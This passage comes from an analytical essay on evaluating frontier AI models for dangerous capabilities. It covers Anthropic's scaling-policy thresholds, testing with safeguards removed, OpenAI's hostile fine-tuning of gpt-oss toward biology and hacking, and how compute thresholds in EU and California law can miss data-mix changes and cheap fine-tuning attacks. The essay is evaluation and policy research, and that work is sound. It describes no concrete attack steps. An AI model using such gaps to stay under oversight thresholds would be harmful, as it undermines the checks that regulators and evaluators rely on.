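Anthropic does something similar with chemical and biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a lower threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed the lower threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it had. It judged that Opus 5 had not passed the higher one.

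This kind of caution helps when a score is borderline, but less when it is zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was on Zero Energy, because a zero may not look borderline to anyone. A safety margin for jumps would have to account for progress on the separate steps, or for what the model can do after some fine-tuning.

Evaluators also remove safeguards before testing. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model for this purpose, and the AI Security Institute disabled the cyber safeguards on the models it tested. Removing safeguards reveals abilities that a model would normally refuse to use, but it does not give the model knowledge or practice it lacks. Testing this way may be enough for a closed model, since outsiders can't freely retrain it unless they steal its parameters. Anthropic lists security against such theft among its protections.

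Anthropic tests several copies of a model during training and looks at the trend across them, which gives some chance of catching a jump early. But if a model does not advance the general frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as trials of how much the model helps people. On the scarce-data view, that exception is risky because a smaller model trained on new chemistry data could overtake a larger one in chemistry while staying behind it on most other tests.

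OpenAI has probably published the fullest attempt to measure the effect of hostile fine-tuning before a model's release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in a programming environment.

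The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a much harder test than switching off refusals, because the training could teach the model new things as well as elicit what it already knew. OpenAI also has more computing power and expertise than most attackers. The test's weak point is its data, since an attacker with a better dataset might get further. The release can't be reversed, and new datasets and training methods will keep appearing after it. The result is also relative to o3, so it doesn't set a permanent limit on what gpt-oss can learn.

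### What compute thresholds miss

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds are useful because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and because large models are the most likely to learn rare material.

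But a change in training data can move a jump below both compute thresholds. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice with exam questions lowered the compute at which ability on MMLU emerged by a factor of about 17. If the same factor applied to a dangerous ability that normally emerges at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could gain it and stay under both thresholds. The factor for a dangerous ability could be much smaller, since most of the MMLU effect probably came from learning the format. It could also be larger if the ability depends on a single rare procedure.

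Compute thresholds are even more likely to miss fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The heaviest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models used about 1/1,800 as much data as the original training. A compute threshold low enough to catch such an attack would also catch a great deal of harmless fine-tuning.

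Regulators and evaluators could treat a change in the data mix as a warning sign, such as a much larger share of text on virology, a new collection of synthetic attack scenarios, or a weaker data filter. Any of these could justify new tests even if the next model used no more compute than the last. Developers who don't want to publish their data mix could show the changes to an evaluator in confidence.

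Snell and colleagues' success with a new data mix suggests one such test. A developer could train a small model on the new mix and fine-tune it on harmless tasks that use related skills. If the small model needed much less fine-tuning than its predecessor, the ability would probably emerge earlier in the large model too. The test would take little compute compared with the main training run, but nobody has tried it on a dangerous skill.

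Forecasts for open-weight models have to account for any fine-tuning that a plausible attacker could afford, so the released model's score is only a lower limit on its dangerous capabilities.

The ARC-AGI-3 competition shows how much specialised work can add. Its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In October, general-purpose models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open had scored below 6% on ARC Prize's list. The competition used a different set of private games, and the winners relied on more than fine-tuning, including methods that adapt to each game during the test. Even so, an estimate of what freely available software could do based on those general-purpose scores would have been far too low.

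### Whether general skill now matters more than rare data

A serious objection to giving data this much weight is that much of the evidence for the scarce-data view comes from small or old models, and the strongest models can now handle situations they have never encountered. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in games designed to be unlike anything public. It worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own compact notation. Opus 5 got better at hacking without special training. A model that can search the web can also look up a rare fact instead of remembering it, and even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use documents in the prompt.

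If dangerous abilities depend mainly on general skill, progress on broad tests is the best warning of them, and details of the data mix add little. This seems partly right. A shortage of facts should matter less for a model that can find information and reason about it than it did for GPT-3, which had only its parameters and a prompt. Li's finding that small models catch up in reasoning but not in factual recall also supports this view for abilities that depend mainly on reasoning.

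The objection goes too far if it means that strong models improve evenly. General skill alone can't easily explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in exploiting software flaws, or the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in its technical report that reasoning models work well when the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games has since weakened the claim that reasoning depends so closely on training coverage, unless the model had practised on many similar games.

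Text was the scarce training data for GPT-3, but for current models it may be practice tasks whose results a computer can check. A program can check within seconds whether a simulated cyberattack has worked, while testing a new biological procedure may take weeks in a laboratory. If such tasks are now the bottleneck, sudden gains should come sooner in hacking than in laboratory biology, and a developer's new training environment would be a better warning sign than a new batch of documents.
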